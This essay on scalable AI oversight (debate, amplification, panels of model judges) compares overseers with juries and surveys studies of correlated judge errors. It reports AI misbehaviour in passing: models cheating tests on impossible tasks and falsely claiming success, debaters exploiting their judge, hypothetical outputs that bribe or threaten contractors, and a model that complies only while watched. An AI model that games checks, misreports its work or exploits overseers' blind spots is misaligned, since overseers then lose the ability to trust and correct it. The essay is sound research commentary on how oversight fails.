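A jury hears the whole case because nobody knows in advance which part will decide it. When Alice presents a computation, Bob has to find the deciding part, and the judge can ignore the rest. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to what the judge reads, although Alice still has to write out every step. In Ought's experiment, by contrast, a true claim failed if the judges doubted any one of its steps.

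The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge applies the rule correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading, and how human value judgements would change the amount. Applying AND to two bits takes no judgement, but in a debate about transit designs, the disputed step might be whether a tunnel in another city is a fair guide to the cost of the proposed one. If the overseer gets that step wrong, the wrong side wins the debate, even if every other step is sound.

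### Errors that debaters can find

Asking more people doesn't remove a systematic error, because most of them would make it on the same question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that overseers are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

His remedy lets Bob replace the overseer's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would still hold if any set of answers that size were wrong. If her case for the tram depends on a single tunnel, Bob can replace the answer about that tunnel. If it depends on several unrelated comparisons, each enough on its own, he may not be able to replace them all. To keep Bob within his limit, a frozen copy of him decides which answers to replace, and the designers test this copy on a sample of questions.

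The fraction of questions that overseers get wrong depends on which questions are counted. Even if overseers are wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally ask, trained debaters may steer their debates towards very strange questions, most of which fall within that 1%. Designers can instead use the transcripts to measure errors on the questions that debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that overseers are seldom wrong on those questions too.

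The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the overseer's. He also suspected that the questions relevant to any one dispute would be such a tiny share of all possible questions that Bob could replace the answers to all of them.

Irving suggested two ways to set ε. When a larger team with more time and expertise gives more accurate answers, designers can use those answers to estimate how often ordinary overseers are wrong. They can also raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". The highest ε that still allows useful work may give the system less protection than it needs.

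Courts don't know their error rate either. But a lawyer has only one trial to find a jury's weak spot, and finding it helps little with the next jury. When one model judges millions of debates, debaters can keep exploiting the same weakness until somebody notices it.

### Copies that fail together

Twelve jurors have lived different lives, so one of them may notice something the others missed, whereas copies of one model have had identical training. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. When they ran one model several times with some randomness, the median correlation between the runs' errors was 1.00, the highest possible. A majority vote of three runs was barely better than a single run.

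For models from different families (separately developed product lines), the correlation was about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the majority will still be wrong about 14% of the time, no matter how many judges vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, treats k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's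 was 71.8%.

People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people answering questions of this kind counted for as much as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. By the same formula, twelve people would count for roughly four to six independent votes, and twelve models for between two and three. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with most people.

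Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A lone juror who is right can hold out if the verdict has to be unanimous, but she is outvoted if a majority is enough.

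Using judges from different model families may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this with 15 models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using two methods that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

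Changing the judges' design more radically didn't help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. On the 84 mistakes that one decision model had made most confidently, language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these answers may be reasonable disagreements rather than mistakes, because the human raters had been divided on most of the first model's items. Still, a developer who wants independent judges has to measure whether their errors differ, since different makers or designs don't guarantee it.

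### Who writes the questions

A neutral judge frames the questions for a jury and filters the evidence, but in iterated amplification this is done by whichever overseer or trained model is working on the larger question. Someone who wants a city to reject a proposed tram line could ask only what a line cost in the most expensive city. The overseer who receives this question can answer it correctly and never learn that cheaper lines exist.

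In debate, an opponent can challenge a misleading selection of facts. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even truthful debaters choose which facts to show and how to frame and order them.

HCH avoids a conflict of interest, because the person who writes a sub-question and the person who answers it are copies of each other and want the same things. But they also have the same blind spots, so if one copy doesn't think to ask a question, the others probably won't either.

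*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making future AI safe. People could save effort by letting an agent choose the few most important papers for them to review. They would then have less evidence to combine, but they would depend on the agent's judgment of which papers were important.

Judges in Russia and in the seditious libel trials kept vital matters from juries, so judges shouldn't be idealized in the comparison with courts. A decomposition tree can at least record every question and who asked it. An auditor could ask a second person to break down the same large question, then compare the two lists of sub-questions to see what the first left out.

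### Work trained to win approval

Trial lawyers choose their words to win, but they seldom learn which sentence persuaded a jury. A model trained on overseers' approval gets feedback on each attempt, and training reinforces whatever earned a high rating. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors remaining in the model's work will mostly be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

Some invented figures show how this can mislead. Suppose a model's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones:

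| | Errors in the reports | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 60 | 14 | 46 |

The reviewers find less than a third as many errors as before and may conclude that the work has become much safer, but they still miss nearly as many errors as they did before.

AI systems can also make mistakes that reviewers of human work wouldn't look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden misbehaviour and puts the words "scheming test" in the file name, which reveals the test to the model being tested. They also cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Reviewers can still catch many such errors, but that will become more difficult as tasks get harder.

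One response is debate, which trains an opponent to try as hard to expose errors as the first system tries to hide them. Experiments will have to test whether the opponent can keep up, and the debaters in Wells's study did learn to exploit their judge. Developers can also choose and train their judges carefully, or require a system to point out the decisions its conclusion depends on. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to be insufficient because human judgement has limits that training can't remove. Low-bandwidth oversight would at least give a persuasive system fewer chances to influence its overseer.

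### Questions that stay contestable

Splitting a task helps most if it eventually leads to questions that one person can answer correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it always does. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model is secretly pursuing goals of its own, and part of their evidence is an experiment on a different model. Someone has to decide how relevant that experiment is, and experts may disagree. Splitting the question further may only produce more questions of the same kind.

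Jurors also face contestable questions, such as whether a man used reasonable force, but the law gives them the authority to settle them. Their verdict usually ends the dispute, even if another jury would have decided differently. By contrast, a model can still be unsafe after an overseer judges it safe.

Bowkis and colleagues answer part of their own objection. Splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if none of the parts is easy. They consider it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research.

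Combining the parts is also difficult, because their errors may not be independent. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error in the theory would make every study miss the model, that chance is at least one in ten.

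Jurors who hear a whole trial may notice that two witnesses got their story from the same person, but if ten overseers each assess one study, none of them can notice that all ten studies depend on the same theory. Whoever combines their answers has to find the connection, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing schemes have no satisfactory way of doing this.

### Replacing discretion with rules

Designers could make overseers more predictable by deciding in advance how they should respond. In the strictest version, a team of safety researchers writes a lookup table of perhaps 100 million questions. Each entry lists the sub-questions to ask and includes simple code for combining the answers. The overseer is only a program that finds the right entry. It can't get tired or take offence as a juror can, and its safety depends entirely on what the researchers wrote.

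Another version keeps a human overseer but gives them a manual. The researchers work out safe ways of splitting questions, test them on people, and train hired workers to apply them. The worker replaces a table that would be too long to write. For example, nobody could list the German translation of every ten-word English sentence, but a trained translator can translate any given one.

A judge's directions are also a kind of manual, but they rely heavily on what jurors already know. A lookup table would have to list every kind of blow and threat, while a judge can just tell jurors to decide whether force was reasonable.

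Wei Dai objected that these versions lose much of what had made amplification attractive, and Saunders had the same worry about low-bandwidth oversight. With a lookup table, researchers have to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning beforehand, and a worker who only follows the manual adds little.

A worker with a manual still has some common sense. They can understand a misspelled question, while a lookup table may have no entry for it. The researchers could add misspelled versions of each question and a thousand sanity checks to flag answers that look wrong, but they can add only what they think of. Low-bandwidth oversight also makes common sense less useful, because a worker who sees a few words at a time is unlikely to notice that something is odd.

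### Training, testing and replacing overseers

AI overseers have several advantages over jurors. Developers can train overseers for months, test them by slipping a few cases with known answers into their work, and stop using any that do badly. Courts can't test a jury this way, and they dismiss it just as it has gained some experience.

Li and Hai used known answers to measure each model's errors on half of their items, and set the number of votes a panel needed to accept a claim accordingly. On the other half, these rules reduced the loss from errors by about 16% compared with a simple majority. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from allowing for each model's error rates and for which kind of mistake was worse. The rest came from allowing for shared errors.

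Gorbett and colleagues devised a check for questions whose answers nobody knows. An auditor asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. One of these statements must be false, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. The auditor can count such cases without doing any arithmetic. In their tests of the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could show that at least 11% were false.

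The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A model trained to be consistent will make mostly errors of that kind, so the check works least well on the models that look most reliable. Even so, courts cannot run such a check, because a jury asked whether a man is guilty would remember that question when asked whether he is innocent.

Developers can also talk to their overseers. Asked about the problem of overseers' motives in *Paul Christiano AMA* (2021), Christiano replied that the overseer in his proposals is a process run by real people, not a person isolated from the world. He compared it to the existing work of contractors who label training data. The contractors and developers discuss unclear cases, disagreements, and the values that the labels might reflect. If a model's outputs began offering contractors bribes or threatening them, the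 developers would treat this as a serious failure, mark the model down and coach the contractors. Christiano also expected most value judgements to come from the wider process, with few left to any individual. He was more concerned that highly optimised outputs might cause overseers to behave badly.

His reply makes examples in which a lone overseer quietly sabotages a project much less persuasive. A jury deliberates in secret and nobody manages it, whereas a developer can watch for strange answers and ask about them. The person who raised the problem admitted picturing an isolated human, but still saw two difficulties. Anyone who answers in their own words makes some value judgement when choosing what to include. And an overseer who thinks a different answer would do more good may give the expected one only to stay on the project.

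A model that imitates this second overseer might learn to comply only while someone is watching. Managing overseers more closely could make this worse, because if developers dismiss people for unwelcome answers, others will have a reason to hide theirs.
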